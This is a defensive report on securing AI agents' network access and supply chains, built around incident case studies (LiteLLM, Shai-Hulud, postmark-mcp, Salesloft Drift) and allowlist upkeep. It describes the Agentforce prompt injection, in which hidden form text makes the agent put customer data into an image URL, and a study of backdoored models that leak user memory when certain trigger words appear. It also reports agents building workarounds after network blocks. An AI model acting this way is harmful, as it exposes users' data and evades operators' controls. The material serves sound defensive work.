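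Attackers have compromised suppliers of agent tools, and customers who learn of a compromise need to act within minutes. OpenAI recommends keeping an emergency way to disable a risky connector or the agents that use it. It treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate steps. Revoking a token doesn't stop work already in progress, and a token that another service already holds may remain valid after the task ends.

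The operator should block the connector at the gateway and proxy, stop the tasks that use it, close open connections, and revoke every credential the supplier had. Someone must then confirm that the old credentials no longer work. The operator must be able to block the connector and stop those tasks without using the supplier's website, which may be down or under the attacker's control.

Velida's application has two such switches that work without a new software release. One revokes the key that the agent uses to call other services, which takes effect within minutes. The other disables the agent's identity, cutting it off from its conversation history and settings. Each stops much more than a single faulty tool. Velida plans to add a switch for each tool, which would let the rest of the agent keep working when one tool is turned off.

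OpenAI advises practising incident response before giving agents broad autonomy, with drills that include a compromised connector and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A drill also shows what the organisation can't do without the supplier. An agent that loses its only model provider stops working, though staff can answer tickets by hand for a few days.

### A record for a ticketing connector

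The record below is for a fictional company whose support agent reads tickets and drafts replies. The connector is a remote MCP server run by the ticketing supplier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer support; the support systems manager is deputy |
| Purpose | Read an assigned ticket and draft a reply |
| Endpoint | mcp.tickets.example, port 443, our account only |
| Data sent | Ticket numbers, search terms and draft replies |
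| Text returned | Tickets from customers and strangers; help articles |
| Code on our machines | None |
| Further recipients | A cloud host and an email delivery company; AI summaries by another supplier, which we have turned off |
| Permitted functions | Read the assigned ticket; search help articles; save a draft as an internal note |
| Refused functions | Send a reply; add a recipient; export tickets; upload files; change settings |
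| Maximum completed effect | A wrong or misleading internal note |
| Forbidden combinations | Web browsing, email and billing tools |
| Credential | Token for one ticket, held by the gateway, valid for 15 minutes |
| Contract | Deletion 30 days after a ticket closes, including logs and backups; 30 days' notice of new subcontractors; 24 hours' notice of an incident; no training on our data |
| Approved state | Tool names, descriptions and input formats from 1 December 2026 |
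| Changes | The gateway refuses new or altered functions until the owner approves them |
| Off switch | The on-call engineer blocks the connector, stops its tasks and revokes its tokens; staff answer tickets by hand |
| Last drill and next review | 3 December 2026; 1 March 2027 |

The refusal to send replies is probably the most important line. A reply goes to whoever opened the ticket, so if the agent could send replies itself, an attacker could open a ticket telling it to look up other customers and include their details in the answer. Account binding wouldn't stop this, because the reply would come from the company's own account.

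With this record, the agent can only save a draft, which an employee reads before sending. Employees get tired and miss things, so the agent's token is also limited to the assigned ticket and can't open another customer's. If the supplier doesn't issue tokens that narrow, the gateway can hold a broader one and refuse requests for any other ticket.

The entry for further recipients takes the most effort to fill in and goes out of date fastest. In this example, the supplier's AI summary feature would have sent every ticket to another company without the agent doing anything unusual.

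### What official frameworks ask

Two of the relevant frameworks address agents specifically. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to keep a trusted registry of third-party components and to restrict agents to an approved, regularly verified list of tools and versions. For procurement, they refer to the US government's guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software. They are also stricter than most vendors about what agents should do, recommending them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which could easily rule out an agent that reads customers' tickets.

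OWASP, a software security non-profit, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025 (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). It lists supply-chain vulnerabilities as one of the ten main risks. An early draft of that entry, *Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities*, explains that agents load tools and prompts while they run, so a list of what the developer shipped may not match what is running.

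The nine controls that Velida quotes from the published entry include an inventory of AI components, curated registries, sandboxes with strict network limits, and a kill switch that can disable a tool across all deployments. They also include pinning prompts, tools and settings by hash, and rolling back automatically if a hash or the agent's behaviour changes. By Velida's own assessment, Biotrackr meets five of the nine fully and four only partly, even though it has one agent and a fixed set of tools. For connectors, OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025) covers authentication, sandboxing, finding servers safely and approval procedures.

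Organisations now apply older, general security frameworks to agents. One is SP 800-53, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls for US federal agencies. Its current revision dates from 2020, before language-model agents were in use. Enhancements to its boundary protection control, SC-7, closely match an egress allowlist. SC-7(5) requires denying inbound and outbound traffic by default, and SC-7(8) requires routing chosen traffic through authenticated proxies. SC-7(10) calls for preventing exfiltration and testing for it regularly. NIST includes the first two in its baseline for moderate-impact systems but leaves out SC-7(10), so an agency can meet that baseline without testing whether data can get out.

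The catalogue also has a family of supply-chain controls. SR-6 covers regular reviews of suppliers, SR-8 covers agreements on notifying customers of a compromise, and SR-3(3) extends contract requirements to subcontractors. An operator can apply all of these to a connector, but none addresses tools whose descriptions change or text that contains instructions to an agent.

NIST plans to fill this gap with overlays, which adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the page for a project that changed its name in October 2026, lists separate overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents. At that point, only the overlay for predictive AI had an available outline. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) lists the agent volume last in the planned release order and gives 2027 as the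 expected completion date for the series. Until then, outside groups are making their own mappings. Open Security Architecture, for example, lists SC-7 among the controls for its agent design pattern, which includes a network allowlist.

NIST's SP 800-161 covers supply-chain risk in more depth. The 2022 revision divides the work among the whole organisation, its business processes and its individual systems, and adds a control for keeping an inventory of suppliers. For a ticketing connector, senior management would set the rules for approving suppliers, the support department would decide whether it needs the connector, and the agent's operator would configure and monitor it. The publication doesn't address agents specifically, but this division helps prevent a developer from accepting a supplier on the organisation's behalf by installing a connector.

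The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires much of this from banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU. It covers digital services that a firm receives on an ongoing basis, which would normally include a hosted model or a remote connector, though it has no rules written for AI agents. Firms must keep a register of their contracts for such services. The contracts must state where the supplier processes data, how the firm gets its data back if the supplier fails, and what help the supplier gives after an incident.

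DORA's requirements are stricter when the service supports a critical or important function. The contract must set conditions for subcontracting and give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the firm needs an exit plan. These stricter rules probably apply to a connector that helps to approve payments, but may not apply to one that drafts replies to general questions. DORA also requires firms to design network connections that they can cut instantly to stop a problem from spreading. A gateway that can immediately block a single supplier would help a firm meet that requirement for its agents.

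## When a trusted third party is compromised

Attackers may still break into a supplier that has accepted every contract term and passed every review. In a supply-chain compromise, they reach the supplier's customers through software or credentials the customers have already approved. How much an allowlist helps then depends mostly on where the stolen data goes.

### LiteLLM and a look-alike domain

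LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs one interface to many model providers. Developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions there, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud. The domain had no connection to LiteLLM, though its name looks official.

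The victims had trusted a genuine package, LiteLLM, from its usual registry, PyPI. Its maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner in the project's build system. According to Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, the attackers probably stole PyPI credentials this way and used them to publish the malicious versions directly. Installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware, while version 1.82.7 ran it only when a program imported the package.

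An allowlist of exact host names would have blocked the upload of secrets to models.litellm.cloud, although the malicious package would still have arrived through PyPI's own hosts. The look-alike name is more dangerous for an operator who builds the list from traffic logs, because a reviewer could easily mistake it for a service the package needs.

Many organisations also run LiteLLM as a gateway between their agents and the model providers. The gateway holds the providers' keys and usually runs outside the agent's sandbox, so it needs its own allowlist. Customers who used LiteLLM's official gateway image were not affected by this attack because the image had pinned dependencies.

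LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer figure is safer for checking exposure, and LiteLLM itself asks anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to investigate.

PyPI also used the download count to estimate that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and took the newest release. The malicious versions averaged about 780 downloads a minute, compared with roughly 1,700 a minute for LiteLLM in a normal week. Some users without a pinned version had never chosen LiteLLM, because an agent framework or MCP server installed it for them.

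Waiting three days before installing any new release, which PyPI calls a dependency cooldown, would have avoided the LiteLLM malware. PyPI received the first of 13 user reports about it 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. The wait would also have avoided the malicious versions of telnyx, a telephony package that the same campaign compromised on 27 March. PyPI quarantined the package after 3 hours 42 minutes.

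### Shai-Hulud and a host that most coding agents need

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms that spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. When someone installs an infected package, the worm steals secrets from their machine. If it finds credentials for publishing on npm, it uses them to infect the victim's own packages, and then spreads to the machines of people who install those packages.

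Wiz, a cloud security company, dates the worm's first wave to 15 September 2025. The worm put the stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories named Shai-Hulud. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* counted over 18,000 public repositories during the second wave, but there were fewer victims because some developers had several.

Attackers continued to use this method in 2026. OX Security's *New Shai-Hulud npm Malware Variant Steals Credentials from 52640 Monthly Downloads* (2026) reported 338 repositories of stolen credentials within hours of a new outbreak in June. On 4 August, attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with over 600 million downloads in the previous month, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*. The August variant also sent secrets to a public GitHub repository, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons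 over 1,300 npm packages*. The security firm Aikido counted 1,381 infected versions of 868 packages, while Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* gives 2,225 versions. The firms may have counted at different times.

An allowlist that permits GitHub would have let these uploads through, and most coding agents need GitHub. Account binding might not have helped either, because the worm steals the victim's GitHub token and could use it to create the repository. A path rule that allows only the organisation's existing repositories suits this attack better, because it stops the worm from creating a new public one.

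A separate rule that allows downloads from npm but not uploads would stop the worm from publishing infected packages from the agent's sandbox. Both rules need TLS interception, and neither protects a developer's laptop or a build server whose traffic doesn't pass through the proxy. Keeping real credentials out of the sandbox also leaves the worm with little to steal.

Operators can't rely on the npm registry to detect even a known worm. In September, *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that four new releases had passed npm's malware scanning with a payload that researchers had already documented.

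### Malicious packages with valid provenance

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source repository and build process produced a package. In several of the 2026 attacks, malicious packages had valid provenance records.

In the wave that began on 11 May 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. According to Akamai, they tampered with a cache used by the project's build system, then published through npm's mechanism for automated releases. The campaign soon reached packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and OpenSearch. Unit 42 notes that the technique required no stolen credential and produced the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance under SLSA, a framework for recording how software was built.

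A signature check would have accepted these packages. Their provenance records were accurate, since the project's official process had built them, but the records did not show that an attacker had interfered with that process. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that a variant found on 8 October 2026 also generates valid provenance records as it spreads. This variant looks for Claude configuration files as well as cloud credentials.

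Signature checks are still useful for detecting cruder attacks. LiteLLM's attackers bypassed the project's release process and uploaded files directly to PyPI. According to PyPI, users can spot such a release by its missing attestations (PyPI's provenance records) if the project normally publishes them. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, the feature behind attestations, only after the March attack, so users would have had no earlier attestations for comparison. A missing attestation is a good reason to block a release from a project that normally supplies one, but releases with valid attestations still need the cooldown.

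### postmark-mcp and a hidden recipient

Postmark delivers email for other companies' applications. In 2025, someone took the code for its MCP connector from GitHub and published it on npm as "postmark-mcp". Postmark says it was not involved with the package. The impostor published 15 harmless versions before adding a backdoor in version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025. The backdoor was a single line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the impostor's server.

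Koi, the security company that found the backdoor, estimated that about 300 organisations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It got the figure of 300 by assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, so Koi's estimate may well be too high.

An allowlist would not have prevented this leak. The connector sent each email to Postmark's genuine service using the customer's own token, so the host, path and account were all correct. The hidden recipient appeared only in the body of the request, and Postmark's servers then delivered the extra copy from outside the customer's network.

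A gateway could have caught the backdoor by checking each email's recipients against the task. Pinning version 1.0.15 would also have kept the backdoor out, and a reviewer comparing that version with the update would have had only one changed line to read. Comparing tool descriptions would probably have found nothing, since Koi says nothing else changed in the update. Removing the package from npm didn't remove it from customers' machines, where installed copies kept sending emails to the attacker.

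### An expired domain on Salesforce's list

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. Noma Security reported a flaw in it on 28 July 2025 and published the details on 25 September. The Hacker News (2025) describes how an attacker could hide instructions in a web form for potential customers. When an employee later asked the agent to process that entry, it would look up other customers' details and put them in the address of an image.

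Salesforce used a Content Security Policy to limit which hosts could supply images. The policy still listed my-salesforce-cms.com after the domain's registration expired (Willison, 2025, *ForcedLeak*). Noma bought the domain for $5 and showed that customer data arrived at its server.

The allowlist still permitted the domain because its host name was the one Salesforce had approved, even though the owner had changed. Roth and colleagues had found expired domains in website policies years earlier, but in this case an agent could also fetch the data and write it into the URL. Salesforce regained control of the domain, corrected the policy and began blocking agents from producing links to URLs that weren't on a trusted list.

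Noma argued that the leak required a way around the policy, but the expired domain may not have been the only one. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's report, includes the full policy, which also permitted images from every address under amazonaws.com. That wildcard covers outsiders' addresses too, so an attacker might not have needed to buy a domain.

### Salesloft Drift and data that bypassed the customer

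Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that let Drift act in those companies' accounts on other services, especially Salesforce. SecurityWeek reports that attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and later took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. The campaign targeted more than 700 organisations.

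The stolen data went from Salesforce's servers to the attackers without crossing the customers' networks, so a customer's egress proxy could neither block nor log the transfer, however carefully the customer had written the allowlist.

The thefts could also be too quick for anyone to interrupt. Cloudflare (2025), a network services company, found that the attacker first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August. The attacker spent several days studying the account, including its limits on requests, and on 17 August exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about the breach six days later.

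The security company Zscaler lost data even though it had stopped using Drift in July. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that Zscaler had left Drift's token active and planned to retire it by the end of August. Salesloft had also passed Zscaler's security questionnaire. An operator who drops a supplier should revoke its tokens the same day, because deleting the allowlist entry doesn't remove access the supplier already has.

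### Accepting tokens only from known addresses

A service can use an allowlist in reverse by accepting a customer's token only from listed IP addresses. For example, Salesforce can be set to reject Drift's token unless the request comes from an address Drift has declared.

Okta used Drift and had restricted the addresses from which its tokens could be used. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) says that someone tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account and failed because the request came from an unauthorised address. Okta calls the restriction the single most important control in preventing a breach. It sells identity products, so it has an interest in telling this story, but its logs matched the indicators that Google had published. Zscaler, which had no such restriction, lost customers' contact details and the text of some support cases, and its security chief named address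 limits as one of the lessons. Cloudflare also recommended them after its own breach.

From late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships, and used them to target its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that Okta, also a Gainsight customer, escaped this similar attack, and credits the same controls.

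The restriction works only if the supplier uses a fixed range of addresses and tells customers what it is, and the service lets customers limit tokens to that range. Salesforce allows this, but Okta says many services don't. Even where the feature exists, Okta's security chief says setting it up can take days or weeks of testing.

An attacker who can send requests from the supplier's own servers also has a permitted address. The Drift attackers had reached Drift's cloud environment, so they might have been able to send requests from there if they had expected the restriction.

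Another option is to bind each token to the program that received it. With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth, the program must prove with each request that it holds a particular cryptographic key, so a copied token is useless without the key. Mutual TLS can provide similar protection using certificates. Neither helps if the attacker also steals the key or takes over the program that uses it.

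Operators can protect their own agents' tokens in the same way. If all of an agent's traffic leaves through one proxy with a fixed outgoing address, the operator can ask each service to accept the agent's tokens only from that address. Malware like LiteLLM's might still steal a token, but the attacker couldn't use it from another machine.

### A model trained to leak

The model itself can also be compromised. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (April 2026), Zhang and Pei trained three open-weight models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, to leak data when a question contained certain ordinary words. One trigger was the combination of "OBS" and "Twitch", which people who stream video often use together. When triggered, the model looked up the user's details in the agent's memory and sent them to the attacker's server in what looked like a search request, while still answering the question.

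Zhang and Pei tested the models on questions about streaming, dementia care and computer science coursework, using invented user data in a sandbox. In each configuration they asked 1,000 questions containing the trigger, and the models attempted the leak 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. With triggers of two or more words, at most 0.3% of ordinary questions led to an attempted leak. Scores on a general test of conversation quality fell by less than 1%, so a customer testing the model before using it would probably notice nothing wrong.

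The attacker's server can also send back text that steers the model into asking the user for more details. Two commercial-style filters for injected instructions, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, let 81–87% of these responses through. Neither inspects the outgoing request, which carries the data out. Zhang and Pei calculated that about 7.8 of 10 personal details would leak within five turns, assuming the user answers every question.

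An exact allowlist should block this version of the attack, because the data goes to a server the attacker owns. Zhang and Pei assumed the agent's search tools could contact any host. They recommend host allowlists with limits on volume and on random-looking text in addresses, but didn't test them. They also suggest preventing an agent from both reading its memory and contacting an arbitrary server in the same run.

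The experiment supports using a control outside the model, since a behaviour hidden in the weights needs no injected text for a filter to find. But an attacker could presumably train a model to send data through a shared service that most allowlists include. An operator who downloads a fine-tuned model from a stranger therefore needs narrow allowlist entries as well as a short list.

### How the cases compare

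The table assumes an allowlist of exact host names that permits only the services each agent needs.

| Case | What the customer trusted | Where the data went | Would the allowlist have stopped it? | What else would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A genuine package on PyPI | A look-alike domain | Yes | A cooldown or pinned versions |
| Shai-Hulud | Genuine packages on npm | Public GitHub repositories | No, if GitHub was listed | Path rules; no real credentials in the sandbox |
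| postmark-mcp | An impostor's connector | The attacker's mailbox, through Postmark | No | Pinned versions; a check on recipients |
| Agentforce | Salesforce's list of image hosts | A listed domain that had expired | No | Removing the expired entry |
| Salesloft Drift | A supplier holding access tokens | From Salesforce directly to the attackers | No | Address limits on tokens; prompt revocation |
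| Backdoored models (experiment) | A fine-tuned open-weight model | The attacker's server | Yes, but nobody tested it | Separating memory from network access |

### Suspending access and revoking tokens

An operator who learns of a compromise should suspend everything the supplier provides, not only the affected connector, because early reports often understate the problem. Salesloft initially said customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

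The platform may suspend a compromised supplier before customers do. Salesforce disabled the connection to Drift on 27 August and all other Salesloft integrations the next day, according to its *Security Advisories*. The Salesloft integration didn't return until 7 September, so customers that depended on it went without it for well over a week.

If the supplier held the stolen tokens, as Salesloft did, the customer should revoke them immediately. Revoking tokens requires more care when the malware is on the customer's own machines. According to Cross, the October variant of Shai-Hulud installs a program that deletes the user's home directory if someone revokes the stolen GitHub token. Sonatype had already advised victims of the August wave to remove the malware, and anything that would restart it, before revoking credentials.

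Waiting to revoke the tokens gives the attacker more time to use them, though. A reasonable alternative is to shut down the infected machine first, so that it can't delete its files, and then revoke the tokens from a clean one. Investigators lose whatever was only in the machine's memory, and they need to copy the disk before anyone restarts the machine. An agent's sandbox is usually easier to deal with because the operator can save its logs and destroy it.

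The operator then has to replace every secret that the malware could have read, including those the agent never used. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that all credentials on any machine that installed the malicious LiteLLM or telnyx versions were exposed. It also recommends checking for leftover malware and unusual Kubernetes activity.

### Working out what was sent

The proxy log is the best place to start when the malware ran inside the agent's environment. In the LiteLLM case, the operator would search it for models.litellm.cloud. A refused connection means the malware ran but couldn't use that route. If the proxy permitted the connection, the log should show when it happened and how much data the machine sent. The malware encrypted the data before sending it, so even a proxy with TLS interception couldn't have read it. The operator would have to list the secrets on the machine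 and assume the attacker has them all.

In other cases, the operator needs records that someone else keeps. An operator can't tell a Shai-Hulud upload from an agent's normal work on GitHub using a log that contains only host names, so they should check GitHub's audit log for new public repositories. Postmark advises checking email logs for suspicious activity. Victims of the Drift breach depended on Salesforce's logs. The attacker deleted the export job from Cloudflare's account, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues advise asking Salesforce support for the exact queries the attackers ran. Operators should find out before an incident which logs a supplier keeps, for how long, and whether customers can search them.

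Stolen records often contain more credentials. Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers could have pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use of them.

### Telling the people affected

Cloudflare notified affected customers on 2 September, ten days after it learned of the breach. It publicly explained which fields the attacker had copied and said that attachments were not among them. It also told customers to replace any credentials they had shared in a support case.

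That advice would have been useful sooner. Cloudflare could replace its own tokens, but only the customers could replace passwords for other companies' services, and they couldn't know they needed to. An operator in this position should send a short warning as soon as it knows credentials may be at risk, and send the details later. Contracts and data protection law may also set deadlines for telling customers and regulators.

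The supplier and the registry also need to know. PyPI acted on LiteLLM after users reported it. Reports about telnyx from users whom PyPI had marked as trusted triggered an automatic quarantine.

### Terms for readmission

Before restoring a supplier's access, the operator should know how the attackers got in and what has changed. LiteLLM gave its customers a fair amount to check. It paused releases, replaced its maintainers' credentials and hired Mandiant to investigate. It also compared earlier releases with the source code and published their hashes. On 30 March, six days after the attack, it released version 1.83.0 from a new build system.

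When CyberScoop spoke to Okta and Zscaler in September 2025, Salesloft had released early findings but had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or how they obtained the tokens. A customer could reasonably have kept Drift disconnected until Salesloft explained both, even after Salesforce restored the integration.

The operator's own systems also have to be clean. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that some companies had published infected packages and used them internally, so restoring a rebuilt machine could restart the infection. Incident responders at Sygnia advise rebuilding the release process from trusted sources. For an agent, this means deleting malicious versions from the internal package mirror and any cached sandbox images before the agent runs again.

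A supplier being reconnected should get new credentials and access to only the functions it still needs. Where possible, its tokens should work only from approved IP addresses. Cloudflare reconnected its suppliers one at a time, each with new secrets, and now replaces those secrets every week. Weekly replacement gives only limited protection. The attacker exported Cloudflare's data about four and a half days after first logging in, so a weekly change would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling in that period. Even if it had, an attacker still inside the supplier's systems could have stolen the new token.

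Some suppliers should never return to the allowlist. For example, an operator that has removed postmark-mcp but still wants its agent to send email should use Postmark's official connector instead and review it as a new entry.

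## Keeping the list current and what that costs

An allowlist needs regular changes even when nobody has attacked a supplier, because agents take on new tasks, suppliers rename their hosts and old services shut down. Staff have to find the first set of endpoints, review requests for new entries, follow suppliers that change hosts, and remove dead entries. Work also stops when an entry is missing. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the staff time all this takes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

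### Finding the first endpoints

Codex users have run into the trial and error that OpenAI warns about. In *Codex additional allowed domains doesn't work*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer couldn't build a website that used Google Fonts. Another user explained that the build contacts fonts.googleapis.com for a style sheet and fonts.gstatic.com for the font files it refers to. If a developer allows only one, the build will fail at the other. The first developer had already listed both, along with five other Google hosts, and the build still failed. Others in the thread suggested storing the fonts in the project, which removes the need for either entry.

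Recording traffic in log-only mode avoids much of this, because a single run reveals all the hosts, whereas a blocking proxy may reveal only the next missing one. A team can also rerun finished work with the draft list enforced. Davidovich and colleagues replayed the reference solutions to their 89 benchmark tasks under their strictest policy before looking at how the agents did. The agents' success rate barely changed on the 50 tasks whose solution still worked (73.8% to 71.8%), but it fell from 70.3% to 54.5% on 32 others that needed a rewritten solution. If last month's projects no longer build under the list, agents will probably struggle with similar projects.

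### Work stopped by a missing entry

An agent that can't reach a host often carries on without it. In another forum thread, *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, a network error stopped Codex from installing a project's packages, and it wrote that it would try running the tests anyway. A developer who doesn't read the log could mistake the resulting test failures for bugs in the code.

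Davidovich and colleagues come closest to measuring the burden. Their strictest policy, which combined the 205-domain allowlist with limits on files and privileges, lowered the success rates of all twelve agents by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised their average cost per task by 16.0% to 167.3%. The agent whose success rate fell least had the largest rise in cost.

The agents rarely gave up early. More often, they ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution. Runs with at least one network refusal averaged 10.5 refusals. The researchers also ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the restrictions. The restrictions roughly tripled the median cost on both tasks, including the one where the agent's success rate hardly changed. Almost all of the increase came from the agent building workarounds, such as compiling its tools from source.

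The allowlist probably caused only a small part of the drop in the success rate. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strictest policy, the rate fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost only their administrator rights. Adding the allowlist, a mostly read-only file system and tighter privilege limits lowered it to 65.1%. These added restrictions had a clearer effect on spending. On the 32 tasks that needed a rewritten solution, costs averaged 1.75 times the unrestricted level without administrator rights and 2.59 times under the full policy.

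Nobody had told these agents about the policy, and a blocked request returned a bare error. An operator could give the agent the list and tell it to stop and report when a host it needs isn't on it. That might prevent many of the workarounds, although the study didn't test it.

GitHub's warnings about blocked requests can arrive after Copilot has already spent a long time on a workaround, because Copilot opens the pull request when it finishes.

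Some failures that look like missing entries have another cause. In *Testcontainers Cloud cannot connect from Codex Cloud*, a user had internet access turned on, but the testing service's SSH and WebSocket connections failed. In *Randomly blocked Internet Access in Codex despite unrestricted-Access Setting*, a user reported that the same package installed in one version of a task but not in another. These are individual complaints, and OpenAI may have fixed the causes since. They still show why someone should diagnose a failure before adding hosts. Entries added as guesses tend to stay on the list after the real fix.

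### Reviewing requests

A reviewer needs to know the host, the command that tried to reach it and the task the agent was doing. Without the task, a request caused by an attack can look like one for a legitimate host missing from the list. In the thread about random blocking, Codex suggested granting access to pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, which was sensible for installing a Python package. If an injected instruction had caused the blocked request, Codex could have suggested the attacker's server in the same way.

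One missing host can also lead to several requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal. If an agent tries four mirrors of the same package registry, the reviewer should approve the one the team prefers and reject the others, because approving all four would leave three unnecessary entries to maintain.

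### Approval fatigue

Approving prompts without much attention is known as approval fatigue. In Anthropic's usage data, users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a newer figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so high approval rates don't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's study of paid testers is stronger evidence. Few of the testers refused a harmful command. According to the developer site Hyrax, they blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

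These figures cover prompts that interrupt someone's work, and they don't separate network access from other permissions. An allowlist reviewer sees fewer requests and has time to look up the host, so they may well do better, but nobody seems to have measured this. A reviewer who handles hundreds of requests a quarter, nearly all of them legitimate, could easily fall into the same habit.

The 84% reduction in prompts comes from Anthropic's internal use of a sandbox that restricts files as well as the network, so the allowlist's share is unknown. The figure also leaves out the time spent configuring the sandbox, and the proxy still prompts the user about each new domain. Even so, a drop that large is a good reason to decide in advance which common hosts to allow.

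Reviewers may pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections must be about design rather than safety, because a plan gives the user more to disagree with. Even so, it seems better to send a reviewer one proposal for a whole project, with a reason for each host, than ten separate requests.

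The options in a permission prompt also affect what people approve. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 study participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. When the prompts offered permissions with built-in limits, such as sending email only to addresses at one company, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts. The study is small, but a request form can easily copy the idea by offering "this host, downloads only, for this task" as its first choice.

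### Suppliers that change hosts

GitHub's *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent* (2026) gave customers two weeks' notice of a change on 27 February. Copilot's agent had been using api.githubcopilot.com for its model and logs. After the change, it would use one of three other hosts, depending on the subscription of the person who started the task. GitHub warned that tasks might fail if customers didn't update their allowlists.

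The change affected only customers who ran the agent on their own machines or on certain private networks. GitHub emailed those who had done so in the previous 60 days, so teams that had not done so in that period had to find the announcement themselves. An organisation with several types of subscription needed several hosts on its allowlist, and moving an employee to a different plan could make that employee's tasks fail.

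On 2 March, GitHub's *Network configuration changes for Copilot coding agent now in effect* (2026) told customers they could drop the old host. Removing an old host is easy to forget because nothing breaks if it stays on the list. Whoever adds the new host should set a date for removing the old one at the same time.

Maiti points out that lists of IP addresses need more frequent attention unless the operator uses a name-aware policy. Maiti's fleet was also inconsistent, with nine agents running on separate machines that had different software versions and security settings. If each machine has its own copy of the allowlist, someone will eventually forget to update one.

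### Dead entries

In May 2026, the Codex preset still included rubyforge.org and jcenter.bintray.com, the addresses of two services that had closed. Both are also on the list that Davidovich and colleagues adapted from Claude Code. GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz*, the German version of its allowlist reference, includes jcenter.bintray.com and gems.rubyforge.org.

JCenter was a repository of Java libraries run by the software company JFrog. JFrog announced in *JCenter Sunset on August 15th, 2024* that it would permanently redirect all requests to Maven Central, the main Java repository. An old project that still uses the JCenter address can therefore get most of its libraries, provided the allowlist also permits repo1.maven.org. JFrog controls the redirect, so keeping JCenter on the allowlist is not an obvious danger, but updating the project is better than relying on the redirect.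 JFrog kept a similar service, GoCenter, running for more than five years after announcing its end, and set 2 February 2026 as its final shutdown date.

RubyForge, which hosted Ruby software, has been gone much longer. LWN's *A brief history of RubyGems.org* says it shut down entirely in 2014. A change record on FreshPorts, which tracks software packages for the FreeBSD operating system, dates the shutdown to 15 May that year and shows FreeBSD's maintainers removing references to it in August. Neither source identifies who controls rubyforge.org now. An operator could look up the registration, but deleting the entry is quicker, and no current project should need it.

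A dead entry becomes dangerous if a stranger gets the domain, as Noma did with a domain on Salesforce's list. It can be hard to tell from outside why a site has changed. FOSS Force (2025) reported in August that the site of Groklaw, once a well-known source of technology law news, was showing an article about crypto casinos, but couldn't tell whether someone had hacked the site or the domain had changed hands.

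OpenAI promises to update its preset based on feedback and changes in developers' tools. But users have little reason to report entries that are no longer in use, so someone has to look for them.

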